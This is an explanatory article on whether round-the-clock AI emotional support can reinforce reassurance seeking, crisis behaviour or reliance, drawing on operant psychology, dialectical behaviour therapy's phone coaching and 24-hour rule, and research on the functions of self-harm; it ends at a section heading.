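# Can always-available AI support reinforce the behaviours it aims to reduce?

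## What does it mean to say that support can reinforce distress?

AI support is emotional help from a conversational AI. People get it from general assistants such as ChatGPT, chatbots built to deliver therapy, and AI companions, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship. All reply within seconds, at any hour, without tiring. Some psychologists worry that this help could strengthen the behaviour it is meant to reduce. Their worry comes from operant psychology, the study of how an action's consequences affect the chance that someone will repeat it.

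In February 2026, the polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). Among adults under 30, the share was one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. The share is much higher in surveys that leave out people who never use AI. *Large Language Models in the UK*, by Enock and Margetts, put it at 31% of regular users.

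Colin, an invented user, has quarrelled with his sister. He lies awake from midnight. At two in the morning he opens a chatbot and writes that he can't stand this any more and has probably ruined things with her for good. The chatbot replies at once, kindly and at length, that one quarrel rarely ends a relationship. He asks again in different words, gets much the same answer, feels better and falls asleep. The next night he is awake again and opens the chatbot at half past twelve.

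Colin seems to have learned something, but it isn't obvious what. He may have learned to describe his distress more strongly or to ask whether things are all right, or he may just have learned that the app works faster than lying there. It's also possible that he learned nothing and the second night was worse.

### The operant vocabulary

Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely. Psychologists call it positive when the consequence adds something and negative when it removes something unpleasant. Colin's chat may involve both, since he receives kind words and his dread goes away. *Expanding contingency learning models of aggression in youth*, a paper on why aggressive behaviour recurs, counts a drop in bad feeling as a consequence, just like a change in the outside world. So the consequence that mattered most to Colin may be a change in feeling that a log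 of the chat wouldn't show.

A consequence reinforces a behaviour if it makes that behaviour more likely, regardless of whether it is pleasant. The psychologist B. F. Skinner distinguished reinforcement from reward in a line reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 2* (2020): "People are rewarded, but behavior is reinforced." Punishment is likewise any consequence that makes a behaviour less likely. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a reply by behaviour analysts to critics of their work with autistic people, describes a driver who takes up two parking spaces and hears a passer-by call it inconsiderate. If the driver parks like that less often from then on, the remark was punishment, whether or not it upset the driver. By the same reasoning, if Colin enjoyed a chat but it didn't change what he does, the chat didn't reinforce anything.

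The phrase "reinforcing distress" is imprecise. Distress is a feeling, and reinforcement strengthens what a person does while feeling it, such as describing it, asking about it or reaching for the phone. A consequence can strengthen these actions without the person intending or noticing it, so suggesting that care or relief helps to maintain someone's self-harm does not accuse them of manipulation.

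Contingency is the degree to which a consequence depends on the behaviour having occurred. We can judge it by comparing how often the consequence occurs with the behaviour and without it. If the two rates are the same, the person gains nothing by doing the behaviour, even if the consequence is pleasant. The chatbot replies to Colin only if he writes, so the reply is wholly contingent on writing. Its warmth may not be contingent on despair, though, because the chatbot might be just as warm when he writes about his plans for the garden. If it is, he doesn't have to be in crisis to get the warmth, which is roughly the idea behind noncontingent reinforcement (giving a person the reinforcer regardless of what they do). Relief is harder to separate from distress, because a person has to feel bad to get it.

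The function of a behaviour is what it achieves for the person in its context, as opposed to its form, which is how it looks from outside. The same words, "I can't stand this any more", may bring Colin comfort, but for someone else they may end an argument, put off a task or bring an ambulance. Clinicians who treat self-injury and aggression in people with developmental disabilities try to find the function through an experimental procedure called functional analysis. *Understanding Self-Restraint in Neurodevelopmental Conditions* lists its four usual conditions: attention, demand, alone and play. The therapist arranges different circumstances and consequences in each condition and counts how often the behaviour occurs.

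What reinforces a behaviour can be surprising. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* describes a participant, Erica, whose destructive behaviour was frequent when it brought her favourite items and close to zero in the attention and play conditions. Attention apparently did not reinforce it, although many onlookers would have guessed it first. Her results were erratic when the behaviour brought escape from demands, so the therapists alternated that condition with play and found more of the behaviour when it brought escape. They concluded that both the items and the escape reinforced it.

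A schedule of reinforcement determines whether every occurrence of a behaviour brings the consequence (a continuous schedule) or only some do (an intermittent one). *Using Functional Analysis as a Framework to Guide Individualized Treatment* offers a rule of thumb that immediate consequences matter more for learning a new behaviour and intermittent ones for maintaining it. A chatbot replies immediately every time, so by that rule it should be very good at teaching people to write to it. It is less clear what would keep the habit going. Anish, Cherian and colleagues (2026), in *The comfort paradox in emotional AI*, compare some AI reassurance to variable-ratio schedules, where the payoff comes after an unpredictable number of tries, as on a slot machine. This comparison seems right only if the payoff is relief, since Colin always gets a reply but can't be sure it will calm him.

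Extinction is the decline of a behaviour that no longer brings its reinforcer. Sometimes the behaviour first becomes more frequent for a while, which psychologists call an extinction burst. For example, someone whose usual message gets no answer might send five more. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) reports bursts in 24% of 113 sets of treatment data, fewer than the field had assumed. The rate was 36% where extinction was the only treatment and 12% where clinicians combined it with something else. Self-injury may be a harder case. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* summarises an older review that found bursts or aggression in 15 of 30 people whose treatment for self-injury included extinction, though these side effects were milder when clinicians also reinforced other behaviour. None of these people were suicidal chatbot users, so the percentages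 can't be applied to that group. But even a brief increase in suicidal behaviour could be fatal, so simply not answering is a bad remedy for any problem AI support turns out to have.

### Three behaviours that support might strengthen

Colin did several things on the first night, and the chat could have strengthened any of them.

The most serious version of the worry concerns crisis behaviour, meaning self-harm, suicide attempts and urgent communications of suicidal distress. The proposed reinforcer is the attention and care that follow a crisis and are scarcer the rest of the time, perhaps along with relief from an unbearable feeling. Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), Marsha Linehan's treatment for suicidal people and people with borderline personality disorder, addresses this possibility with a 24-hour rule, under which a client has no between-session contact with the therapist for a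 day after self-harm or a suicide attempt. An AI's attention could reinforce crisis behaviour in this way only if the person found its replies to a crisis better than its replies to an ordinary bad day. For example, Colin might get a tip about sleep when he writes "I'm a bit low", and tenderness only when he writes "I can't stand this".

Colin also asked twice whether he had ruined things. Reassurance seeking is repeatedly asking others to confirm that a feared thing is not so. The proposed reinforcer here is the drop in doubt, so this is negative reinforcement. Anish and colleagues describe a loop in which distress prompts the asking, the answer brings relief, and the relief makes the person more likely to ask again. They think AI may strengthen this loop because asking an app takes so little effort. Their opinion paper presents no new data, and they think the effect is conditional, and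 most likely with very frequent use and an AI that rarely prompts the user to reflect. If they are right, Colin never finds out whether the dread would have faded without an answer. This is why some reassurance seeking counts as a safety behaviour, an act that relieves a fear and so prevents it from being disproved.

Colin also went to the AI before trying anything else, at least on the second night. The proposed reinforcer for this behaviour is quick relief for almost no effort. Suppose he knows a breathing exercise and has a friend who would take a call. Both might work, but more slowly and with more effort. If the chat always brings relief sooner, he becomes less likely to try the exercise or the friend first, and he gets out of practice with both. A user in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) described dependence on chatbots as "hindering my ability to seek help from friends, family, or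 professionals".

That complaint applies only if the user had someone else to ask. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of harms in AI companionship, felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". If that feeling was accurate, the chatbot didn't displace anyone, and without it the participant would have had nobody to talk to.

These behaviours need to be distinguished because a single design could reduce one and increase another. An AI that is equally warm whatever Colin writes does not reward messages about a crisis more than other messages, but it may also make him more likely to turn to it first.

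### How an AI differs from a friend

A patient friend could reinforce all of the same behaviour, but an AI mostly makes reassurance quicker and easier to get. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) points out that chatbots are available 24 hours a day, have no jobs and can't get bored, and that users owe them nothing in return. If Colin rings a friend at two in the morning, the friend may not pick up. By the third time he asks the same question, the friend may sound impatient, and next week it may be Colin's turn to listen. These frictions are unpleasant, but they also limit how much reassurance he gets, without anyone having decided to limit it.

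The properties that could make AI a strong reinforcer are largely the ones that make it useful. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) asked 73 Belgian psychology students who had used chatbots for this purpose why they did so. The most common reason was constant availability (63%), and 47% found a chatbot easier to talk to than a real person. One account in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, describes the value of getting support "instead of waiting for permission, an appointment, or another person". That seems useful for a teenager who needs a parent's consent to see a therapist.

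An AI also has no stake in how Colin does. A friend loses something if Colin gets worse and loses sleep if he keeps calling, so the friend has reasons both to help him and to want him to need less help. The company behind the AI does have a stake, but it may differ from the friend's. Smith and colleagues note that Microsoft judges its companion chatbot XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session.

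### What would show harmful reinforcement

Good support makes people feel better, so feeling better after a chat doesn't show that the support is reinforcing distress. Colin could feel relieved and then need the app more next week, or less, or never again.

Frequent use doesn't show that support reinforces distress either, because distressed people look for more help. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, compared with almost half of those with severe psychological distress. Heavier users could therefore well be unhappier even if every chat helped them. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* found that students who were more dependent on chatbots were also more anxious, but it acknowledges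 that the anxiety may have come first.

Clinicians' impressions deserve some weight, but they have the same weakness. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) describes a British Psychological Society poll in which 80% of 197 practitioners were concerned that clients were becoming too reliant on AI. Practitioners mostly meet people who are still struggling, so they would not see someone who had two good conversations with a chatbot and moved on.

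Relief also doesn't always lead to more use. Over half of the Belgian students called the chatbots helpful, but 68.5% used them for mental health only rarely and none did so daily. Smith and colleagues cite a two-week study of new users of Replika, a companion app, whose daily sessions fell from about 20 minutes on the first day to about 10 from the third day on. Those users may not have needed support, so the study offers little evidence about someone in Colin's state. Still, it counts against the idea that a pleasant chat, available at all hours, must lead to more and more use.

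Harmful reinforcement is hard to show because the target behaviour has to increase as a result of the consequence that followed it. Someone has to choose the behaviour in advance and count it directly. If the behaviour is sending messages that ask whether the sister is still angry, minutes in the app are not an adequate substitute. The count has to rise above Colin's own earlier level, and the rise has to depend on the consequence, which calls for a comparison like the one Erica's therapists made. The app could offer reassurance in some weeks, or to some users chosen at random, and otherwise respond differently, such as by asking what the user thinks is likely. If requests rise equally under both responses, a bad month is a better explanation than reinforcement.

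The behaviour also has to leave him worse off. If the message at half past twelve replaced another ninety minutes of lying awake, the first night's relief may well have reinforced the messaging to his benefit.

A company could run such a comparison on its own product to study reassurance seeking or how early people turn to the AI. For crisis behaviour, the evidence has to be more indirect, because it would be unethical to withhold care from suicidal people at random to see whether they harm themselves less. Much of the thinking about it comes from therapists who had to decide when to take patients' calls.

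## Why does dialectical behaviour therapy restrict contact after self-harm?

Lawson and Farquharson recount in *First do no harm* (2025) that Linehan, who was once a psychiatric inpatient, came to believe that the staff's efforts to help her were positively reinforcing her suicidal behaviour. Dialectical behaviour therapy, which she later developed, gives suicidal people more access to their therapist than most therapies do, but restricts part of that access for a day after self-harm.

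*Dialectical Behavior Therapy for High Suicide Risk* (Linehan, Korslund and colleagues, 2015) describes the four parts of standard DBT: an hour of individual therapy each week, two and a half hours of group skills training each week, phone calls to the therapist between sessions, and a weekly one-hour meeting where therapists help one another with difficult cases and exhaustion. Many clients have borderline personality disorder, which involves intense emotions, unstable relationships and often repeated self-harm. In the group, they learn to pay attention to the present moment, get through a crisis without making it worse, manage their emotions and deal with other people. Phone coaching exists because someone who has practised a skill in a quiet room may not be able to use it at home in the middle of an argument.

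### What happens in a coaching call

If Colin were in DBT and rang his therapist on the evening of the quarrel with his sister, he would probably reach voicemail. In *Phone Coaching in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (2019), Alexander Chapman, a Canadian psychologist who trained with Linehan, writes that he almost never answers clients' calls directly. He asks them to leave a short message saying what kind of help they need, and he usually calls back before he goes to bed.

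When they speak, Colin tells the therapist what happened, what he has tried and what he wants help with. *Enhancing Mental Health and Medication Adherence*, a plan for a DBT-based programme for men recently diagnosed with HIV, tells staff to reinforce clear requests like this, since some people only hint at what they need. The therapist briefly acknowledges how upset he is, then turns to what he can do. In *Introduction to Inter-Session Contact*, a set of training talks for DBT therapists, Vaughn suggests asking "what skills could you use given what you've told me so far?" Colin might decide to do the breathing exercise he already knows, and not to text his sister before morning.

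The steps are similar when the danger is greater. *Possible Role and Function of AI Conversational Agents in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* gives the example of a patient who calls with strong urges to self-harm after a poor exam grade. The therapist says the distress makes sense after working so hard, then plans the rest of the evening with the patient. If the risk warrants it, the therapist also helps put the means of self-harm out of reach.

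Calls usually last five to fifteen minutes, according to Chapman's *Phone Coaching in DBT (Part 1)* (2019), and don't solve the underlying problem. Vaughn tells clients this directly when they have a long-running problem with a parent or spouse. The chatbot told Colin that one quarrel rarely ends a relationship. A DBT therapist would mostly help him get through the night without knowing whether the quarrel had ended his. They would review the call at the next session, and his diary card would show how many times he had been in touch that week.

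### An open line before the crisis

Vaughn calls DBT the only psychotherapy that requires contact between sessions. In her 1993 manual, which Chapman quotes, Linehan writes that suicidal patients "must be told that they can call their therapists at any time", including at night and on holidays if necessary.

Vaughn's patients don't need a crisis to justify a call. Vaughn warns that if therapists insisted on a reason, some patients would become more likely to have a crisis, because a crisis would earn them contact. So Vaughn rehearses a phone call with patients, sometimes at the first meeting, and never picks a crisis for the rehearsal. With one patient whose calls had become unpleasant for both of them, Vaughn asked to hear more good news than bad. The therapist in *Patients with Borderline Personality Disorder who are Chronically Suicidal*, a case report, went further and arranged calls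 every Monday and Friday, whatever had happened, with a patient who found it hard to ask for help and tended to let problems build up until they became a crisis.

None of this provides an instant reply. Vaughn distinguishes 24-hour contact from 24-hour availability, which no person can offer, and doubts that even a computer could. Chatbots now come close to offering it. Vaughn also mentions an argument that a therapist who always responded immediately could do harm, but gives no evidence for it.

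DBT therapists disagree on whether more urgent messages should get a faster reply. Chapman asks clients not to leave messages reporting suicidal thoughts or urges, and tells them to use emergency services or a crisis line if they can't wait for him. Some of his colleagues want clients to signal how urgent a call is, so they know how quickly to ring back. Their approach seems safer in an emergency, but it also means clients get a faster reply when things sound worse.

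### The 24-hour rule

The 24-hour rule covers only contact between sessions, so a scheduled session within the 24 hours goes ahead. Clients can also still use emergency care, and Vaughn tells therapists to give them a list of backup contacts at the start of treatment, which may include a colleague as well as emergency services. If a client rings the therapist anyway, the therapist checks for immediate danger and keeps the call as short as possible.

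One reason for the rule is that a worried, gentle phone call straight after self-harm might reinforce it. Chapman cites a model of self-injury in which other people's responses sometimes maintain it, and a diary study in which support after self-harm predicted self-harm the next day. Under the rule, a client can get the therapist's attention by ringing while an urge is building, but not by acting on the urge. When a client self-harms without trying to call first, Vaughn treats that as a problem to discuss in its own right.

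The other reason is that coaching after self-harm comes too late. Coaching is meant to help the client find an alternative to self-harm, but Vaughn explains that, from the client's point of view, self-harm has already solved the problem by bringing relief. *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Prada, Perroud and colleagues, 2018) likewise describes self-harm as a dysfunctional but very effective way to reduce unbearable suffering.

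This second reason explains why a skills call might be pointless, but not why a therapist should refuse to talk. It also fits suicide attempts badly, since a person who wanted to die and survived may be as distressed as before. And it shows a limit of the first reason, because if relief from a terrible feeling keeps someone's self-harm going, the therapist's silence doesn't remove that reinforcer.

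The rule assumes that contact with the therapist is reinforcing, but for some people it isn't. One of Chapman's clients found phoning him so embarrassing and frightening that a call straight after self-harm might have been a punishment. She complained about the rule for several months and almost persuaded him to drop it. When he said he was open to changing it, she told him she would be more comfortable if he stuck to the treatment as designed.

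Chapman was glad to have kept the rule, because he wanted to rule out even a remote chance of making his client's self-harm worse. He accepts that a therapist may sometimes set it aside, given a strong rationale and ideally some evidence about what reinforces the client's behaviour. Vaughn asks for consistent data showing that contact after self-harm does not reinforce it. Both put the burden of proof on the therapist who wants to take the call. That is a sensible way to handle a small risk of grave harm, but if a client might also come to harm because she can't reach her therapist, the same caution is a reason to answer.

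### When the therapist has to talk anyway

DBT therapists usually exempt adolescents from the rule. Chapman explains that a teenager may be less able to cope with the aftermath of self-harm, judge whether an injury needs medical attention or get emergency help. He suggests that therapists consider some form of the rule for older adolescents who can do these things. Some adults can't, so age seems to be a rough stand-in for whether a person can stay safe alone for a day.

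If a therapist does have contact with a client soon after self-harm, Chapman advises being no warmer or more responsive than usual. The therapist should offer less reassurance, get to business quickly and spend less time than usual on the phone. He wants to avoid giving the client anything potentially reinforcing that they would not have received without the self-harm.

Some of these restrictions go further than his aim requires. If the therapist were exactly as warm and available as on any other day, the client would already gain nothing by self-harm. A shorter, cooler call or a day without calls makes contact worse after self-harm than at other times.

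### Does the rule punish people?

Restricting contact after self-harm may be a punishment in the operant sense. If losing phone contact with the therapist for a day leads a client to self-harm less, the loss was a punishment, whatever the therapist intended. DBT therapists describe the rule as a way to avoid reinforcing self-harm, but the client may not feel any difference between that and being punished.

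Lawson and Farquharson sought out people who had experienced or seen negative effects of DBT, and interviewed eight who had received it and seven who had delivered it. One client, whom they call Sophie, said that having to wait 24 hours to contact the team felt like "a rejection" and "escalated" her self-injury. If she was right, the rule increased the behaviour it was meant to reduce. Because of how participants were chosen, the study can't show how common her experience is.

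Vaughn argues that a call after self-harm does little except relieve the client's shame and guilt, and that these feelings are sometimes a client's only motivation to change. But almost all of the clients whom Lawson and Farquharson interviewed said that DBT had left them ashamed or lowered their self-esteem, and one said she now tends not to ring duty lines or speak up when she feels bad. She was describing DBT as a whole, not this rule. Still, a treatment that depends on people calling early could become much less effective if shame makes them call less. The rule also depends on honesty, since a client who wants to still be able to call could choose not to mention the self-harm.

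The Carlat Report's *Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, a short guide for clinicians, answers the charge of abandonment by pointing out that someone else fills in during the 24 hours. That addresses the danger of leaving a person without help, but probably does less for someone who feels that their therapist has turned away. Vaughn adds that clients generally understand the rule when a therapist explains it at the start. Perhaps most do, but therapists may not hear from those who don't. Sophie, for example, had waited so long for DBT that she didn't want to seem to be "just moaning".

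The 24-hour rule is easier to defend when clients can call before they self-harm, and some can't. A therapist called Nadia told Lawson and Farquharson that she couldn't offer phone coaching because her employer, a health service trust, didn't give her a phone. *Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology* (van Leeuwen, Sinnaeve and colleagues, 2021) describes research on DBT in the US veterans' health system, where every barrier that staff rated as impossible to overcome concerned phone consultation. If a service that can't offer phone coaching kept the rule, it would restrict contact after self-harm without offering the earlier contact that justifies the restriction.

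### Therapists' limits, and a client who called too often

Much of what limits calls in DBT has nothing to do with self-harm. Therapists "observe limits" by noticing when a client's calls are becoming more than they can sustain and telling the client. These limits vary between therapists and from week to week, with illness, travel or a new baby. Chapman has colleagues who take calls around the clock and others who stop at six in the evening. He advises against setting strict limits in advance, though he does tell clients when he sleeps and that he will be less helpful at night. In *Phone Coaching in DBT (Part 2)* (2019), he suggests that after a half-hour call, the therapist could say that five to ten minutes would be a relief and probably more helpful, and ask the client for ideas.

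Chapman learned the value of this from a client who rang him several times a week. The client always seemed to feel better afterwards and thanked him profusely, and Chapman found the calls gratifying and thought he was doing good work. Then he began to feel a mild dread when the client's number came up. He also noticed that the calls weren't becoming less frequent, though he would have expected them to if the client were learning to use the skills alone. When he raised this in a session, they worked out that ringing Chapman had become the client's main way of regulating his emotions. They gradually reduced the calls while the client practised other ways to tolerate distress.

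This looks like the habit Colin may have been forming when he opened the app at half past twelve. Each call seemed to go well. The problem was what the calls had replaced, and the 24-hour rule would not have caught it. Chapman's first clue was his own weariness, which a chatbot would never feel. His second was that the number of calls wasn't falling, which anyone who keeps count can see.

### How often clients call

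Clients like this one seem to be uncommon. Oliveira and Rizvi (2018), in a study also titled *Phone coaching in Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, examined therapists' records for 51 adults with borderline personality disorder in a six-month DBT programme. Clients averaged 2.55 calls or texts a month, but among the 35 who completed treatment, four made 56% of the contacts. Chapman reports that those four each made between 79 and 143 contacts over the six months, so the heaviest user averaged more than five a week.

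People who had recently been suicidal did not call more than others, and neither did people with more severe problems at the start. People on lower incomes did call more, perhaps because they had fewer other places to turn. These findings count against the expectation that the most suicidal clients will call the most. They don't show whether calls reinforced any behaviour, because the study compared people by their history before treatment and didn't follow what each person did after a call.

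Clients with eating disorders also made few, short calls in a 2011 study by Limbrunner and others, which Chapman summarises. Fewer than half used phone coaching during 13 weeks of DBT, and the average call lasted about six minutes. Vaughn cites the study as evidence that clients rarely break the 24-hour rule.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues describe a study by Chalker and others in which clients who were in touch more often were more satisfied, stayed in treatment longer and had a greater decrease in psychosocial problems. Coaching may have helped them, but clients who are losing faith in therapy may also stop calling before they drop out, which would produce the same pattern.

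An older finding bears more directly on the rule's purpose. After the first trial of DBT, a critic objected that therapists in ordinary care couldn't be on call around the clock. Linehan and her colleague Heard replied that clients in the two groups had made about the same number of calls a month. In ordinary care, the number of calls was correlated with the number of episodes of self-harm and attempted suicide, but in DBT it was not. Linehan took this as evidence that DBT weakens the link between suicidal behaviour and contact. It may well do so, but the 24-hour rule forbids calls just after an episode, so the rule would weaken the correlation even if it had no effect on how often people harmed themselves.

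### What the trials can and can't settle

van Leeuwen and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2021 and found no randomised trial of what phone coaching adds to DBT, nor even a study comparing clients before and after they got it. They thought such a trial would be delicate with suicidal patients, but that a Dutch trial of a different treatment suggested it was feasible.

That trial concerned schema therapy, another long-term treatment for borderline personality disorder. Nadort, Arntz and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of outpatient schema therapy for borderline personality disorder*, randomly chose half of the therapists at each centre to be available by phone outside office hours in a crisis. After a year and a half, 42% of the 62 patients had recovered, and the extra access had made no detectable difference on any measure. The three-year results in Nadort (2012), *Wild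 at heart and weird on top*, were similar, with recovery in 48% of patients with access and 50% of those without. Patients used the phone as unevenly as in DBT, and nine of the 31 with access never called outside office hours.

Nadort concluded that schema therapists could stop offering out-of-hours calls. Patients whose therapists were on call specifically for crises also did no worse, although Vaughn thinks this arrangement could encourage crises. The trial was large enough to detect only a medium to large difference, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

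In a 2015 trial designed mainly to test DBT's skills training, Linehan and colleagues randomly assigned 99 women at high risk of suicide to standard DBT, individual therapy without skills training, or skills training with a case manager. Women in the first two groups could phone their own therapist after hours, while those in the third had to ring a crisis clinic. Suicide attempts fell in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Among women who harmed themselves during the treatment year, those who could phone their therapist but had no skills training harmed themselves most often. Skills training may therefore matter more than after-hours access to one's own therapist, but the groups differed in too many other ways for the trial to isolate the effect of phone access.

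There seems to be no trial of the 24-hour rule itself. A trial could compare adults under the usual rule with adults whose therapists take calls after self-harm but are no warmer than usual, so nobody would lose any help. For now, the case for the rule depends on indirect evidence that other people's responses can strengthen self-harm.

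## Does the response of other people strengthen self-harm and crisis behaviour?

Other people's responses do strengthen self-harm in some people. Experimenters have varied how carers respond to self-injury and found that this changes how often it happens. But the people in those experiments had developmental disabilities, and the evidence is much less direct for people who are suicidal or who harm themselves in private.

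### Experiments on carers' responses

Brian Iwata and four colleagues set out functional analysis, the method Erica's therapists used, in *Toward a functional analysis of self-injury* (1994, first published in 1982). The person goes through each of the four conditions many times. In the attention condition, the therapist is busy with something else and turns to the person with concern only after a self-injury. In the demand condition, the therapist sets tasks and gives the person a short break after each self-injury. In the alone condition, nobody is there to respond. In the play condition, the therapist is friendly throughout and asks for nothing, so self-injury gains the person nothing and the count from these sessions serves as a baseline.

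If the count is highest in the attention condition, the therapists infer that attention reinforces the self-injury, and if it is highest in the demand condition, they infer that escape from demands reinforces it. Frequent self-injury in the alone condition needs another explanation, because nobody was there to respond. Behaviour analysts call the function in this case automatic, meaning that the self-injury produces its own reinforcer, such as a sensation or relief from one.

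*The functions of self-injurious behavior* (Iwata and colleagues, 1994) pooled 152 of these analyses, covering about 4,000 sessions over 11 years. Escape was the most common function, at 38% of cases. Attention or access to food and objects accounted for 26%, and automatic reinforcement for another 26%. The remaining cases had several functions or gave unclear results. Other people's responses therefore maintained the self-injury in about two-thirds of cases, more often by letting the person out of something than by giving them attention.

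Self-injury, like Erica's destructive behaviour, can have more than one function in the same person. In *Pre-Treatment Assessments to Identify Treatment Components for an Adolescent with Subtype-3 Self-Injurious Behavior*, an adolescent named Gerard sometimes injured himself when nobody was interacting with him, which pointed to an automatic function. His therapists then tested attention, objects and escape, and he injured himself most in the escape condition. If they had stopped after the first result, they might have planned a treatment that didn't address escape.

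These experiments are the best evidence that other people's responses can reinforce self-injury, because the therapists controlled the responses. They are weaker evidence about what maintains self-injury at home, because a therapist in the attention condition responds to every self-injury and to little else, which few families do.

The results also may not apply to everyone who self-injures. *The Prevalence of Self-injurious Behaviour in Autism*, a meta-analysis, describes the operant account as the most influential and best supported one for people with an intellectual disability. Their self-injury falls when they learn another way to communicate that can replace it, which suggests that the self-injury was getting them something. For autistic people without an intellectual disability, there are early signs that a different explanation may fit better.

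### What people report

Nobody could run these sessions with suicidal people, so researchers instead ask people why they self-harm, or follow them through their daily lives. Most of this work concerns self-injury without suicidal intent, and much of it uses a model that Matthew Nock and Mitchell Prinstein proposed in 2004. The model distinguishes four functions of self-injury, according to whether the consequence is a change within the person or between people, and whether it adds or removes something (Störkel, 2023, *Ambulatory assessment of antecedents and consequences of non-suicidal self-injury*).

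| | Adds something wanted | Removes something unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Within the person** | Feeling something instead of numbness | Relief from distress |
| **Between people** | Comfort or attention | An end to a conflict or a demand |

Estimates of how often people self-harm for social reasons depend on how researchers ask. Störkel cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 46 studies by Taylor and others, in which between 32% and 56% of people said they had self-injured to communicate distress or get more support, though most also gave other reasons. The figures are much lower when researchers ask about a particular act soon after it happened. Störkel reviewed 35 articles that followed people through daily life and found that, on average, people gave relieving or controlling bad feelings as a reason for about 45% of their acts. They gave communicating with someone as a reason for between 2% and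 17% of acts, depending on the study.

Both sets of figures could be right. Someone who has self-injured a hundred times can truthfully say that it was sometimes a way to get help, even if that was true only three times.

The social functions of self-injury also include more than getting attention. In *Untangling the Impact of Social Context on Non-suicidal Self-injury*, Turner (2015) questioned 60 adults who had injured themselves recently and repeatedly. Nearly 88% reported at least one social function. The most common were caring for oneself, setting boundaries with other people and showing toughness. Only 35% said they ever self-injured to influence someone.

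People may also under-report social reasons for self-harm because they find them embarrassing. Turner's participants completed a scale that measures how much people tailor their answers to look good. Those with higher scores were more likely to say they self-injured to regulate their emotions, and less likely to mention revenge or bonding with friends.

Even honest answers wouldn't settle the question, because people can be unaware of what reinforces their behaviour. Recording what happens after self-injury would be more useful. Störkel, Hepp and others did this in a study of 51 women who self-injured often. For two weeks, the women answered five prompts a day on a phone and filed an extra report each time they self-injured, 155 times in all. If other people's responses were reinforcing the behaviour, the women should have had more positive encounters or fewer negative ones afterwards, but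 they had neither. They gave getting help or attention as a motive for eight of the 155 acts.

Other people did matter in this study, but mainly before the self-injury. The women were more likely to self-injure around the time of negative encounters, and the more an encounter distressed them, the more likely they were to self-injure later. An argument beforehand may therefore matter more than a friend's kind reply afterwards.

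The study doesn't rule out social reinforcement. The women had self-injured for almost ten years on average, and other people's responses might have helped to establish the behaviour even if they no longer follow it. Störkel also points out that even an occasional consequence can maintain self-injury. If a parent responded to one act in twenty, an average over 155 acts might not show it.

Relief is the leading alternative explanation, although the evidence for it is less consistent than people's own accounts suggest. In Störkel's review, negative feelings fell after self-injury in four of the seven studies that examined this, and in one they kept rising. In Störkel's own sample, distress fell after self-injury, but when women resisted a strong urge, it rose for a while and then fell too, so some of the relief that people credit to self-injury might have come without it.

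Still, the reason people most often give for self-harm is relief from their feelings, which doesn't require anyone else to respond. If they are even roughly right about their reasons, attention can only partly explain why most self-harm continues.

### What 60 diaries showed

The study that seems to support social reinforcement most directly is probably the one Chapman published in 2016 with Brianna Turner, Rebecca Cobb and Kim Gratz, which he cites to defend the 24-hour rule. Turner's dissertation appears to analyse the same diaries in more detail, and its results are weaker than a one-line summary suggests.

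The 60 participants kept diaries for 14 days. Three times a day, they rated their urges to self-injure, the support they felt they got from partners, friends and parents, and any conflict. Thirty-one of them self-injured during the fortnight, on a combined 90 days. In 70% of cases, nobody else knew. The other 27 acts came from ten people. A romantic partner knew about 25 of these acts and was present for 14.

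Support reinforces self-injury only if it increases after the act and that increase makes another act more likely. The diaries offer some evidence for the first step. People felt about half a standard deviation (0.48) more supported on the day after an act that someone knew about. After an act that nobody knew about, the increase was 0.15 and could easily have been chance. This difference is consistent with other people responding to the self-injury, although the margins of error for the two figures overlap.

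There is little evidence for the second step, that support strengthens later self-harm. Turner found that people who felt more supported than usual on one day had slightly stronger urges to self-injure the next (0.12 standard deviations for each standard deviation of support), but this link disappeared when the analysis included conflict. Each standard deviation of support was also associated with 12% higher odds of self-injury the next day, though the plausible range ran from 4% lower to 32% higher. On calm days, more support predicted lower odds of self-injury the next day.

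The two steps also aren't linked, because Turner's second analysis measured the effect of support on all days, whatever had prompted it. It therefore doesn't show whether support given because of self-injury has a different effect from support given for other reasons.

Turner suggests other explanations for the findings. Self-injury may change how people feel, so that they see the same friends and partners as more supportive. Support may hold back an urge for an evening, but the urge may return the next day when the support has gone. Obvious help may also leave someone feeling weak or incompetent. And a bad week could increase both support and urges without either causing the other, since people who are visibly struggling get more help and have more urges.

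In 77% of reports about self-injury that someone else knew about, participants said it had made no difference to their relationships. The remaining reports were evenly split between closer and more distant relationships.

People had weaker urges and self-injured less on days when they felt more supported. This could be because people feel less supported on terrible days. But *Experiencing and resisting nonsuicidal self-injury thoughts and urges in everyday life*, which also reports two-week diaries from 60 adults, found that support earlier in the day predicted weaker urges later. Any harmful effect of support the next day has to be weighed against this benefit.

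Longer-term studies give little sign that self-injury brings people lasting support. In *What happens when you tell someone you self-injure?*, adolescents who had confided in someone reported declining support over time from their friends and from the people closest to them outside the family, while those who kept their self-injury secret reported an increase. *Differential Psychological and Social Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Spanish Youth*, a 2026 study, found that young people with more support at the start were less likely to be self-injuring later, but this link did not hold once the analysis accounted for their other difficulties. Changes in support made no detectable difference to whether they were still self-injuring. Neither study could detect day-to-day reinforcement, but both are evidence against the idea that supportive friends and families generally keep self-injury going.

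### Emergency visits and later suicide attempts

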